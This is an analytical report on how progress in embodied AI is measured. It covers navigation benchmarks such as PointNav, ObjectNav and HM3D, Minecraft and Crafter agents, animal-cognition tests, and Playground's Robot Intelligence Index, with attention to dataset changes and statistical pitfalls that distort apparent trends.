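Without a position sensor, an agent has to estimate its movement by comparing successive camera images, which roboticists call visual odometry. Small errors affect every later position estimate. If an agent misjudges its heading by 2° at the start and then walks 10 m, it ends up about 35 cm to one side of its goal, outside the usual limit of 20 cm. Datta and colleagues, who also proposed soft SPL, trained a separate network to estimate movement and gave its estimates to the navigation policy in place of sensor readings.

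In 2021 the winner succeeded in 96% of episodes with an SPL of 0.74. With perfect position readings, 99% and 0.76 were possible, so having to estimate its position lowered its scores only slightly. Large-scale training had taught agents to navigate around obstacles to a known point, and better estimates of their own movement let them keep track of where that point was.

The organizers considered PointNav solved and discontinued it. This made sense, because the remaining 0.02 of SPL left almost no room to distinguish a better agent from a lucky one. PointNav policies are still used in larger systems. Many ObjectNav agents now use one to walk to a point that another component has chosen.

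Finding an object proved very different from reaching a known point. Khandelwal and colleagues report that an agent trained with DD-PPO's method scored zero for both success and SPL on the 2021 ObjectNav leaderboard.

### Did ObjectNav success really more than double in a year?

The best ObjectNav success rate in the table rises from 24% in 2021 to 60% in 2022, but between those two competitions the organizers switched the test to different buildings and cut the number of object types from 21 to six. Deitke and colleagues also report that Habitat-Web, a family of agents that learned from human demonstrations, reached 34% on the 2021 test and 60% on the 2022 test. The 2022 version had some extra training, so the difference isn't entirely due to the easier test, but a large part of it probably is.

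The starting point is uncertain too. The success rate of the 2020 competition winner is usually given as 25.3%, but Qu and colleagues give 14% for that year. Success had either more than doubled or quadrupled by 2023, depending on which figure is right. Qu and colleagues conclude too much when they take the rise from 14% to 59% as evidence that agents had become much better at recognizing objects, because the later agents had fewer kinds of object to recognize.

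A flat score can mislead as well. The best success rate hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, but in 2023 agents had to control their speed continuously instead of choosing from a short list of moves.

The RoboTHOR competition gives a cleaner comparison. It uses artist-designed rooms instead of scans, and its leading success rate rose from 28% to 47% in 2021, then to 65% in 2022. Khandelwal and colleagues achieved the 47% with a simple agent that used image features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The same agent scored 34% with features from a standard image-classification network, so the better features alone added 13 points. The 65% came from ProcTHOR, which also used CLIP but first trained in 10,000 computer-generated houses. Both agents learned with DD-PPO's method, which had scored zero in Habitat but could produce a leading agent with better image features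 and, in ProcTHOR's case, many more training houses.

### Zero-shot agents, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, much of the work on ObjectNav has used zero-shot agents, which aren't trained on the task. In *AERR-Nav*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) list results for ten such systems, including their own. The table includes six of these systems. The HM3D results use version 0.1 of that dataset.

| Year | System | HM3D success | HM3D SPL | Matterport3D success | Matterport3D SPL |
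|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ZSON | 25.5% | 0.126 | 15.3% | 0.048 |
| 2023 | L3MVN | 50.4% | 0.231 | 34.9% | 0.145 |
| 2024 | VLFM | 52.5% | 0.304 | 36.4% | 0.175 |
| 2025 | BeliefMapNav | 61.4% | 0.306 | 37.3% | 0.176 |
| 2026 | ASCENT | 65.4% | 0.335 | 44.5% | 0.155 |
| 2026 | AERR-Nav | 72.3% | 0.356 | 47.9% | 0.187 |

This series is more consistent than the competition results because the buildings and object types stayed the same. Success nearly tripled on HM3D and slightly more than tripled on Matterport3D. Another system, MerNav, reached 50.8% on Matterport3D in early 2026, according to *SkillNav* (2026).

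"Zero-shot" systems haven't been trained to find the kinds of object in the test, but they can include parts that have learned to navigate. ZSON was trained on a related task, finding the place shown in a photograph. AERR-Nav and the agent that Lan and colleagues built use a pretrained PointNav policy to walk.

On HM3D version 0.1, Lan and colleagues reached a success rate of 68.75% in August 2026 and *CSG-Nav* (2026) reached 58.9% in November, both below AERR-Nav's 72.3% from March. Several papers published after AERR-Nav report the best success rate in their own comparison tables, but the tables in these two papers don't include AERR-Nav. CSG-Nav used small models with about four billion parameters, so it may be an advance in efficiency, which a success rate doesn't measure.

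### One agent, three success rates

Scores are even harder to compare across dataset versions. HM3D version 0.2 has corrected object labels, different episodes and more test buildings. *MarvisNav* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports one system's scores on both versions and on Matterport3D. The table combines these figures with those from *SkillNav*.

| | HM3D v0.1 | HM3D v0.2 | Matterport3D |
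|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,195 |
| Buildings | 20 | 36 | 11 |
| Kinds of object | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| VLFM (2024) | 52.5% | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| WMNav (2025) | 58.1% | 72.2% | 45.4% |
| SkillNav (2026) | 69.7% | 75.9% | 48.3% |
| MarvisNav (2026) | 60.5% | 81.2% | 42.1% |

MarvisNav's success rate was almost 21 percentage points higher on version 0.2 than on version 0.1. On version 0.2, the gain from VLFM to MarvisNav was about 18 points in two years. Comparing VLFM's 52.5% on version 0.1 with MarvisNav's 81.2% on version 0.2 would inflate that gain to 29 points.

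SkillNav scores nine points higher than MarvisNav on version 0.1 but five points lower on version 0.2. This may be partly because the SkillNav team left out version 0.1 episodes with faulty labels or navigation data, while Wang and colleagues ran the standard set. If 5% of the full set were faulty and SkillNav failed all of those episodes, its score would be about 66% instead of 69.7%, which would put it below the result of Lan and colleagues.

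The step limits differ too. MarvisNav can take 500 small actions, while SkillNav has only 40 steps but begins each with a full look around, so the two limits aren't directly comparable. The stated distance limit for success also varies, with Huang and colleagues giving 0.1 m and most others 1 m. This may be a difference in wording, because Habitat can measure the distance to a marked viewing position near the object instead of to the object itself.

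Wang and colleagues checked all 1,000 episodes of version 0.2 by hand and found problems in 52. In some, a hole in the scan made the object unreachable. In others, the label didn't match the visible object, or the part of the building the agent could reach contained no such object. If all 52 are impossible, a perfect agent would score 94.8%, and MarvisNav, which scored 81.2%, solved about 86% of the valid episodes.

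Faulty episodes and the choice of success rule can also change how trained agents compare with zero-shot ones. Uni-NaVid, which was trained on millions of navigation samples, has a published success rate of 73.7% on version 0.2, about ten points above VLFM's. In their StopWatch study, Liu and colleagues removed the episodes that failed an audit and applied their own success rule. VLFM, which had no training on ObjectNav, then beat Uni-NaVid on every task.

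### Better eyes, better searching or better memory?

An agent's success rate could rise because it recognizes objects more reliably, searches more sensibly or remembers more. Researchers can estimate how much each ability contributes by switching it off or by counting the failures due to each cause.

In the MultiON competition, agents have to find several objects in order. The 2022 winner completed 60% of episodes when the objects were colored cylinders and 40% when they were realistic household objects. Deitke and colleagues attribute the difference to the realistic objects being harder to detect.

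Recognition was still the main problem for MarvisNav four years later. On each of its three test sets, 58% to 65% of its failures came from mistaking something else for the goal. On Matterport3D, these mistakes accounted for a third of all episodes. Eliminating them could raise its success rate there from 42% to at most 75%, if the agent then found the right object every time.

SkillNav's main problem was instead running out of steps, which happened in 13.4% of episodes on HM3D version 0.2. Its much shorter step limit may be part of the reason. It stopped at the wrong object in 10.7% of episodes.

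Replacing SkillNav's small vision-language model with Gemini 3 Flash raised its overall success rate from 71.6% to 75.9%. Success rose from 57% to 73% with televisions and from 49% to 57% with plants, but didn't change with sofas and toilets. The SkillNav paper concludes that the stronger model mainly helps with objects that are hard to identify. But the share of episodes that ended at the wrong object rose by one percentage point, and the whole improvement came from fewer episodes running out of steps. The stronger model may have detected televisions that the agent would have passed with the weaker one.

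The biggest recent gain in search on HM3D version 0.1 came from learning to use stairs. Huang and colleagues split the episodes by whether the goal was on the agent's starting floor.

| System | Same floor | Different floor | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 64.6% | 0.4% | 52.8% |
| ASCENT | 72.6% | 33.3% | 65.4% |
| AERR-Nav | 75.8% | 62.5% | 72.3% |

Judging from the figures for VLFM and ASCENT, the goal is on a different floor in about 18% of episodes. These episodes account for roughly 11 points of AERR-Nav's gain over VLFM, and the other 82% account for roughly nine. The split is approximate, since the two add up to a point more than the reported gain. More than half of the improvement since 2024 therefore came from episodes that VLFM almost never solved. When AERR-Nav runs out of places to explore on one floor, it searches saved images for an object or staircase it missed.

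Better choices about where to look next made a smaller difference. AERR-Nav scored 67.2% when it always headed for the area that looked most relevant to the goal. It scored 72.3% when it also considered how much it could learn from each area, adjusted the balance between these two criteria as it explored, and consulted a language model at doorways.

Asking a vision-language model for advice more often can lower an agent's success rate. Lan and colleagues' agent asks for advice when the only unexplored areas are far away. Making it ask whenever it chose which unexplored area to visit, near or far, lowered its success rate from 68.75% to 64.80%, which was no better than the 65.35% it achieved when it didn't ask the model about these choices at all.

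**Memory.** MarvisNav draws the available routes on the camera image and colors each one by whether unexplored space remains beyond it, and a vision-language model then picks a route. On HM3D version 0.2, Wang and colleagues changed only how the system presented this information to the model.

| What the model could see about earlier exploration | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.9% | 0.354 |
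| A written summary of the last ten places visited | 73.6% | 0.366 |
| Marks on the places already visited | 76.5% | 0.406 |
| Routes colored by what remains unexplored | 81.2% | 0.425 |

Memory added nine points when the model saw it as colors on the routes, but less than two when it came as text. The text contained less information than the colored routes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. It does show that a system can store its history and still benefit little from it, as Garg and colleagues found with scene graphs.

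Even without this memory, MarvisNav scored eight points higher than VLFM. It had a newer object detector, a newer vision-language model and a different way of choosing routes, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. The whole series from 2022 to 2026 has the same problem, because most new systems changed several parts at once. Running VLFM's original search method with a 2026 detector would show how much of the rise comes from better object recognition alone.

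The rise also isn't a good measure of progress in language models. AERR-Nav achieved its 72.3% with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and swapping in either of two other models lowered the score by less than two points. MarvisNav's success rate varied somewhat more, from 76.0% to 81.2% across six models. Most of these systems use the language model for occasional guidance and use other software for mapping, walking and much of the object detection.

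### Why the routes haven't become more direct

SPL has risen much less than the success rate. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average SPL of successful episodes, which is 1 if the agent always takes the shortest route. On HM3D version 0.1, this average was 0.49 for ZSON in 2022, 0.58 for VLFM in 2024 and 0.49 for AERR-Nav in 2026. Agents find the object far more often than in 2022, but their successful routes are about as indirect as before.

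Some of this inefficiency is unavoidable when an agent has to search for its goal. The 2021 PointNav winner, which knew where its goal was, averaged about 0.77 SPL per success. Newer agents also succeed in harder episodes, which may require longer searches and lower the average. Trips to other floors don't fully explain the inefficiency. When the goal was on the same floor, AERR-Nav's success rate was 11 percentage points higher than VLFM's, but its SPL was only slightly higher, at 0.381 compared with 0.373.

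Designers also sometimes accept longer routes so that agents succeed more often. For example, CSG-Nav moves around near a possible goal to check that it is the right object. This makes its decision to stop more reliable but lowers its SPL.

Routes can improve without any change in the success rate. With the stronger vision-language model, SkillNav found toilets as often as before, in 125 of 166 episodes, but its SPL for them rose from 0.350 to 0.464. On Matterport3D, its SPL is 0.255 compared with MerNav's 0.195, although MerNav succeeds slightly more often.

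### The highest scores so far

The highest success rate on any version of HM3D is 86.9%, reported by Ieong, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *GLAM*. Their system learned from expert routes through HM3D's training buildings, so it isn't zero-shot. They tested it on only half of the version 0.2 benchmark and warn against comparing the result with scores on the full set. A comparison with BSC-Nav, an earlier system they ran on the same episodes, is safer. The new system's success rate was 8.4 points higher than BSC-Nav's 78.5%, but its SPL was only slightly higher, at 0.484 compared with 0.477.

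On complete test sets, the best zero-shot results are 81.2% on HM3D version 0.2 (MarvisNav), 72.3% on version 0.1 (AERR-Nav) and 50.8% on Matterport3D (MerNav). Version 0.2 is the closest to saturation. If its 52 faulty episodes are impossible, agents can improve on MarvisNav's score by at most about 14 points, and faulty episodes would account for more than half the failures of an agent that reached 90%.

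ObjectNav as a whole has much more room for improvement. The best zero-shot agent still fails half of the Matterport3D episodes, and tests with a wider range of goals are also far from solved. Liu and colleagues built two new tests of this kind, in which the goal can be almost any kind of object. Their system scored highest on all six benchmarks they used, but it succeeded in only 56.4% of episodes on one of the new tests and 49.9% on the other.

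## What have game worlds such as Minecraft shown about progress in long tasks?

Most of the navigation and household tasks described so far end within a few hundred actions. Games can run for hours, and what a player can do late in the game depends on what they found or made earlier. Minecraft is the usual choice for research on long tasks. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world of blocks, then breaks blocks to collect materials and crafts these into tools that can break harder blocks.

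Since 2019, researchers have trained agents to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, which lies deep underground. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists 12 items that the player has to obtain, ending with the diamond. The player chops a log, cuts it into planks, and uses these to make sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can break cobblestone, which provides material for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and the furnace melts the ore into an ingot. The player needs a pickaxe made of iron to dig out the diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The chain of dependent items is a better guide to difficulty than the number of actions, because the game reads the controls 20 times a second and chopping a single log takes 60 actions.

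A long chain of steps can also make a modest improvement at each step look like a large one in the final success rate. If an agent completed each of the 12 steps 90% of the time and could not retry a failed step, it would get a diamond in 28% of episodes. At 95% per step, it would get one in 54%.

An agent that learns by trial and error would have nothing to learn from if it were rewarded only for diamonds, because random play never produces one. So researchers usually reward the items the agent must obtain first, too.

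### From no diamonds to one episode in five

More than 1,000 people registered for the 2019 MineRL competition, which Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) describe in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. The agent received a small image and a list of the relevant items it was carrying, and it could craft an item with one command. Teams could use over 60 million recorded steps of human play, which Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) announced in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*. But each agent could practice for only eight million steps, or about 110 hours of play.

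No agent found a diamond. The winning agent came within a step or two of finding one, but it averaged 61.6 points over 100 episodes. That is less than the reward for a single iron ingot, so most of its episodes must have ended well before that stage.

OpenAI had much more success by teaching an agent from web videos in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). Such videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their actions. It trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the player's actions from the images before and after them. This network then labeled about 70,000 hours of web video with actions, and a second network learned to imitate the players. Finally, the agent practiced with rewards for 1.3 million episodes, or more than 20 years of play.

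VPT played Minecraft seeing only the screen and using a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. It collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 15% for human players who had the same goal and time limit. It completed the next step, making a diamond pickaxe, in 2.5% of episodes, compared with 12% for people.

Both the videos and the practice were necessary. An agent that practiced without the videos never learned to collect logs reliably. With only the videos, the agent made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players made 5.44. Practice could also destroy what the agent had learned from the videos. When Baker and colleagues removed a penalty for departing from the imitated behavior, the agent never got past crafting tables. They suspect that while practicing the early skills, it forgot the later ones before they had brought any reward.

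### A diamond without human examples

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced the system in 2023 and published a version in *Nature* in 2025, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each action. A second network learns to choose actions by practicing on these predictions instead of in the game. The predicted sequences are only about 15 steps long, so a third network estimates later rewards.

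All ten trained agents found at least one diamond during 100 million steps of play, but they couldn't do so reliably. By the end of training, only 0.4% of episodes produced a diamond.

Scientific American (2025) reported that DreamerV3 takes around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. The whole training run also took nine days on a computer, with 64 copies of the game running at once, and the agent's combined experience came to about 58 days of play.

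The researchers also made the game easier to learn. The agent could craft with single commands, and it didn't have to hold a key down for long to break a block. It earned a point for each of the 12 items, so it didn't have to discover which of the game's hundreds of items mattered. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) cites the simplified actions and the hand-designed reward as limits on the result.

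### Why the success rates don't form a trend

| System | Learned from | Observations | Controls | Episode | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL winner (2019) | Human play and up to 110 hours of practice | Image, inventory | Simplified | – | None |
| VPT (2022) | 70,000 hours of video and over 20 years of practice | Image | Mouse and keyboard | 10 min | Almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | About 1,400 hours of practice | Image, inventory, health | Simplified | 30 min | 0.4% |
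| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 2,541 hours of recorded human play | Image | Mouse and keyboard | 60 min | 0.7% |

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) set Dreamer 4 a different problem from VPT's, which is why its results look like a step back. Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings and never practiced in the game, a restriction that might be necessary for a robot that could break things. Under the same test conditions, a version of VPT without the practice stage usually got no further than sticks, although it had learned from about 100 times as much data.

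Dreamer 4's 0.7% diamond rate is based on seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, so its 95% range is about 0.3% to 1.4%. Even if the conditions had matched, that rate would not be clearly better than DreamerV3's 0.4%.

The progress is therefore in what each system could do without, not in the last column. VPT didn't need simplified controls, DreamerV3 didn't need human examples, and Dreamer 4 didn't need practice in the game.

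### Crafter's score for breadth

An agent that learns every step except the last scores zero if the benchmark measures only how often it obtains a diamond. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, to measure a wider range of skills. It has 22 achievements, such as drinking water, waking up safely after sleep, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond. The agent sees only the squares around it, so it has to remember where it found water and which areas it has searched.

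Crafter combines the results in a geometric mean:

Score = exp((1/N) × Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

N is the number of achievements, and sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement *i*. Adding 1 to each sᵢ prevents a single zero from reducing the score to zero.

Suppose there are only two achievements, and an agent collects wood in 90% of episodes and diamonds in none. Its score is √(91 × 1) − 1, or 8.5. Raising wood to 95% increases the score only to 8.8, but raising diamonds to 1% increases it to 12.5. With an ordinary average, the extra wood would give the higher score, 47.5 compared with 45.5. The geometric mean rewards breadth because a small gain on a rare achievement is a large proportional gain. But this also means a few lucky diamonds can noticeably raise an agent's score.

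In 2021 the best agent, DreamerV2, scored 10.0, compared with 50.5 for human experts and 1.6 for random actions. The experts unlocked about 14 or 15 of the 22 achievements on average, so their score is not the percentage of achievements they unlocked. For trained agents, the rates cover every episode of a one-million-step training run, including the early ones, when the agent plays poorly. The score therefore depends on how quickly an agent learns as well as on how good it becomes.

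### Tests from animal psychology

If an agent fails to get a diamond in Minecraft or scores low in Crafter, the result doesn't show which ability it lacks. Animal-AI instead uses short tasks, adapted from experiments with animals, that each focus on one kind of ability. In an example from *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), the agent can't move while a ball that earns a reward drops behind a wall. Once it can move, it has to go to the ball, which it can no longer see. Psychologists use similar tests to find out whether infants, apes and parrots keep track of hidden objects.

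The organizers of the Animal-AI Olympics competition kept the test tasks secret so that teams could not train on them. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared the entrants with children aged 6 to 10, who did significantly better than even the best agents. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), this was true in all ten categories except food retrieval, numerosity (judging quantities) and "internal modeling". The comparison included only 59 children, so the lack of a significant difference in those three categories doesn't show that the agents were equally good.

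Language models also did worse than children when *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) tested them in Animal-AI without extra training. Newer models have done well on *CheeseBench* (2026), which adapts experiments on rodents. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, and GPT-4.1, an older model, in 55.6%. In the radial arm maze, which tests whether an animal remembers where it has already been, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, while the best open-weight model succeeded in 10% of trials. CheeseBench's tasks differ from Animal-AI's, so these results don't show that models have caught up with children. The experiments are also classics, so a model may recognize them from its training data.

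### One agent in many games

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays many games instead of pursuing one long goal. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the agent as a Gemini model trained further in ten virtual worlds, mostly on recordings of human play. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. In those worlds, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced players. However, the tasks were short, and some had time limits of only three seconds.

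The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games that it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed 26 of 50 kinds of task at least once, compared with two for SIMA 1. It also beat SIMA 1 in ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024. The tasks were hard for people who had never played these games, who succeeded on their first attempts in about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks. Minecraft's controls and scenery were new to SIMA 2, but Gemini's training data contain a great deal about the game. ASKA is a fairer comparison because much less had been written about it.

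Without the extra training, Gemini Pro succeeded in only 7.0% of tasks in the ten training worlds and the smaller Flash-Lite in 3.2%, so knowing about games was not enough to play them well.

### Finishing the whole game in 2026

In October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reported a much longer task. Four agents started with nothing in a new world and had to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. This required gathering materials in a second dimension, the Nether, finding an underground stronghold, and entering a third dimension through it. They had iron tools after 14 minutes and reached the stronghold after about 13 hours. The dragon died after 27 hours and 14 minutes. 爱范儿's *菜就多练？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng, adds that the team had diamonds in under two hours.

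The agents played by writing 2,783 programs instead of using a screen and keyboard. The programs used Mineflayer, a library that supplies a character's position, health, inventory and surroundings as data and provides ready-made high-level actions. The agents therefore didn't need most of the visual recognition and fine control that VPT and Dreamer 4 had to learn.

The agents also died 605 times, each about once every 11 minutes. In DreamerV3's version of the game, a death ended the episode. In this run, characters came back to life, and teammates could recover their lost items. The run is strong evidence that agents can keep pursuing a goal for more than a day and recover from hundreds of failures. But it was a single run on the Easy setting, so it doesn't show how often they would succeed.

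*LiveCraft* (2026) tests agents built on Claude Code and Codex in Minecraft without Mineflayer's simplifications. The agents must play from images, using basic actions, while the game keeps running. They still struggled when given more time to think, and further experiments pointed to perception, fine control and long-term memory as the main obstacles. Benchmarks that pause while the model thinks, as *GameWorld* (2026) does with its 34 games, can't measure how much slow responses matter.

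Hours of play alone are a poor measure of progress. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports a 141-hour Minecraft test in which GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system. The agent spent part of that time farming potatoes after an exploding monster caught it.

### Exploration or knowledge of the game?

A Minecraft agent that starts without prior knowledge has to discover that it needs wooden tools to mine stone and stone tools to mine iron, while an agent that has learned from text or video may already know this. Obtaining a diamond can therefore be evidence of exploration in one system and of prior knowledge in another.

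DreamerV3 provides the best evidence of discovery, although its rewards indicated which items to obtain. VPT's success depended heavily on what it had learned from people. The Gemini agents received no plan, but players have described every step needed to reach the dragon online, so we can't tell from Faldor and colleagues' run what the agents worked out and what the model had already learned. The agents still had to do some exploring, because knowing that a stronghold exists doesn't reveal where it is in a new world.

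A newly generated Minecraft world, like a new Memory Maze, has a layout the agent can't have memorized, but its rules are the same as in every other Minecraft world. SIMA Team went further by testing SIMA 2 in scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a description or an image. SIMA 2 could walk to named landmarks in realistic scenes that did not exist when it was trained. The team gives no success rates for these tests, and a generated street still contains familiar things such as doors and trees. The tests are evidence that SIMA 2 wasn't relying on memorized scenes, but it may still have relied on general knowledge of what places look like, which a useful agent should have.

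Testing whether an agent can discover rules requires rules it doesn't already know. Researchers could run the same agent in ordinary Minecraft and in a copy with shuffled recipes, where an iron pickaxe might require sand and flowers. A large drop in success would show that the agent had relied on recipes it already knew. Some of the drop might occur because the agent kept trying the old recipes in a world that looked familiar. A third version, with the new recipes but unfamiliar names and materials, would help distinguish an agent that can't discover rules from one that is slow to abandon the rules it knows.

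## Can many benchmarks be combined to measure how fast agents improve?

A single benchmark seldom shows a long trend, because it is too hard for agents at first and too easy later. PointNav's organizers, for example, discontinued the task once the winner had nearly reached the maximum score.

BEHAVIOR-1K, which tests agents on household chores, was among the harder benchmarks in late 2025, with a best success rate of 12.4%. With so few successes, small differences decide the ranking. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks NVIDIA's entry second on the hidden test, although it beat the winner on the public test, 14.4% to 11.2%.

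Benchmarks for robot arms have become too easy within months. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best policy's expected score is at least 50% on 90% of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Time from release to saturation |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | At most 12 months |
| SIMPLER, Google robot tasks | 7 months |
| SIMPLER, WidowX robot tasks | 21 months |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | Saturated at release |
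| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes | 16 months |
| RoboDojo | Not saturated after 4 months |

This definition is easy to meet. Two policies that succeed 60% and 95% of the time on every task both meet it, even though the benchmark still shows a clear difference between them. But even on RoboDojo, the share of tasks on which the best policy's expected success rate was at least 50% rose from 11% to 44% in the four months after the benchmark's release.

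To see a trend over several years, researchers therefore have to join short-lived benchmarks together.

### Putting different tests on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, so a new model that scores 40% on the second is more capable than one that scores 40% on the first. This method can compare two models even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index of general AI capabilities that works this way, using statistics that educators developed to compare students who sat different exams.

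In November 2026, Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, published a similar analysis for robots. Its Robot Intelligence Index gives each system a rating, and a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

Odds that A outscores B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051, and the robot policy π0, which was the best in the index in October 2024, has about 1250. The ratings use the same scale as chess ratings, so a difference of 801 points means that GPT-6.2 Astra should outscore π0 about 100 times for every time it loses (10^(801 ÷ 400) ≈ 100).

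Two systems that have never been tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through a third that shares benchmarks with both. Suppose B outscores A at odds of 10 to 1 on the benchmarks they share, and C outscores B at 10 to 1 on some others. The scale then puts C's odds of outscoring A at 100 to 1. This works if one general ability explains most of the results, but it can fail if the benchmarks test different skills, such as stacking blocks for A and B and opening doors for B and C.

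### A doubling every five weeks

According to Playground, the leading system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. Each doubling adds 120 points to the leader's rating, so its growth sped up from about 24 points a month to about 24 points a week.

The next table shows how the odds grew. Playground reports that they rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the following three months, and the two August figures are calculated from these increases.

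| Date | Leading system | Odds of outscoring π0 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | π0 | Even |
| August 2025 | – | About 5 to 1 |
| August 2026 | – | About 11 to 1 |
| September to early November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, then three others | About 20 to 1 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 50 to 1 |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 104 to 1 |

Most of the recent rise came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points to the record in eight days in November. GPT-6.2 Astra is 317 points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. The record therefore rose by only 36 points in the roughly two months before those eight days, slower than the old trend of 24 points a month.

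The index is good evidence that the best systems made a large jump, but weak evidence that progress now has a steady doubling time of five weeks, because a curve fitted to a few large steps depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. The choice of baseline also matters, since the odds doubled more slowly in the year to August 2026, taking more than nine months, than over the full two-year trend.

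The method Ho and colleagues use to detect accelerations looks for a single date when progress sped up. Epoch AI's summary of their work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, notes that real accelerations may be more gradual. The robot data are also hard to interpret, because progress came in steps. Several more months of releases would show whether November was the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

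Playground also found that language models working as coding agents produced most of the acceleration, while dedicated robot models stayed on the slower two-year trend.

### What odds of 100 to 1 mean

The rating reflects how often one system scores higher than another, which also depends on how precise the scores are. It doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is 100 times as capable as π0, or that its odds of completing a task are 100 times as high.

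Suppose two agents have true success rates of 55% and 50%. If each attempts 100 episodes, the better agent gets the higher score about 76% of the time, which is odds of about 3 to 1. With 1,000 episodes each, it does so almost 99% of the time, or odds of about 80 to 1. On the index's scale, those odds correspond to leads of about 200 and 760 points. Larger tests could therefore widen the gaps between ratings without any change in the agents' abilities.

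Nobody can check odds of 100 to 1 by counting wins either, because that would take well over 100 benchmarks that both systems had attempted. Only five of the benchmarks that Playground follows go back to January 2025. The figure relies on multiplying smaller leads together.

Using π0 as the baseline also makes the odds look dramatic. π0 is easy to outscore on NVIDIA's simulated RoboLab benchmark, where it succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts (6.4%) and ranked 20th out of 21 policies. A stronger fixed baseline would lower the odds by the same factor at every date, so the choice doesn't affect the growth rate.

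Playground's forecast helps clarify the difference between winning and succeeding. On the physical robots of the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the top language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Playground projects a rise to nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, or to about one in four at the two-year pace. If the odds of success themselves doubled every five weeks, the rate would pass 99% within a year, so Playground evidently assumes that a rise in rating brings a smaller rise in success.

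In the forecast, the cost per completed task also falls from $115 to about $12, entirely because fewer attempts fail. If each attempt costs $11.50, a success costs $115 when one attempt in ten succeeds and about $13 when nine in ten do.

### Is progress speeding up, or only the percentage?

Success rates can appear to accelerate even when agents are improving at a steady rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of its episodes, and its odds of success double every five months.

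| Months | Success rate | Gain in the last ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – |
| 10 | 3.9% | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 13.9% | 10.0 points |
| 30 | 39.3% | 25.4 points |
| 40 | 72.1% | 32.8 points |
| 50 | 91.2% | 19.1 points |
| 60 | 97.6% | 6.4 points |

The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) rises by the same amount in every row, but someone who watched the percentage would report a breakthrough around month 30 and a slowdown after month 40.

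Real results can also sound different depending on which measure is used. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports results from Ember-0, a test by the company XDOF in which a physical two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The success rate rose by 21.6 percentage points and slightly more than doubled, the odds of success nearly tripled, and the failure rate fell by about a quarter. These descriptions are all correct, but none shows acceleration, because that requires results from at least three dates.

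Ember-0 shows that the November jump extended beyond simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

Playground has measurements at three dates for the five benchmarks it has followed longest. The share of tasks that the best policy completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Progress in the second period was nine times as fast as in the first when measured in percentage points, and about seven times as fast in log-odds.

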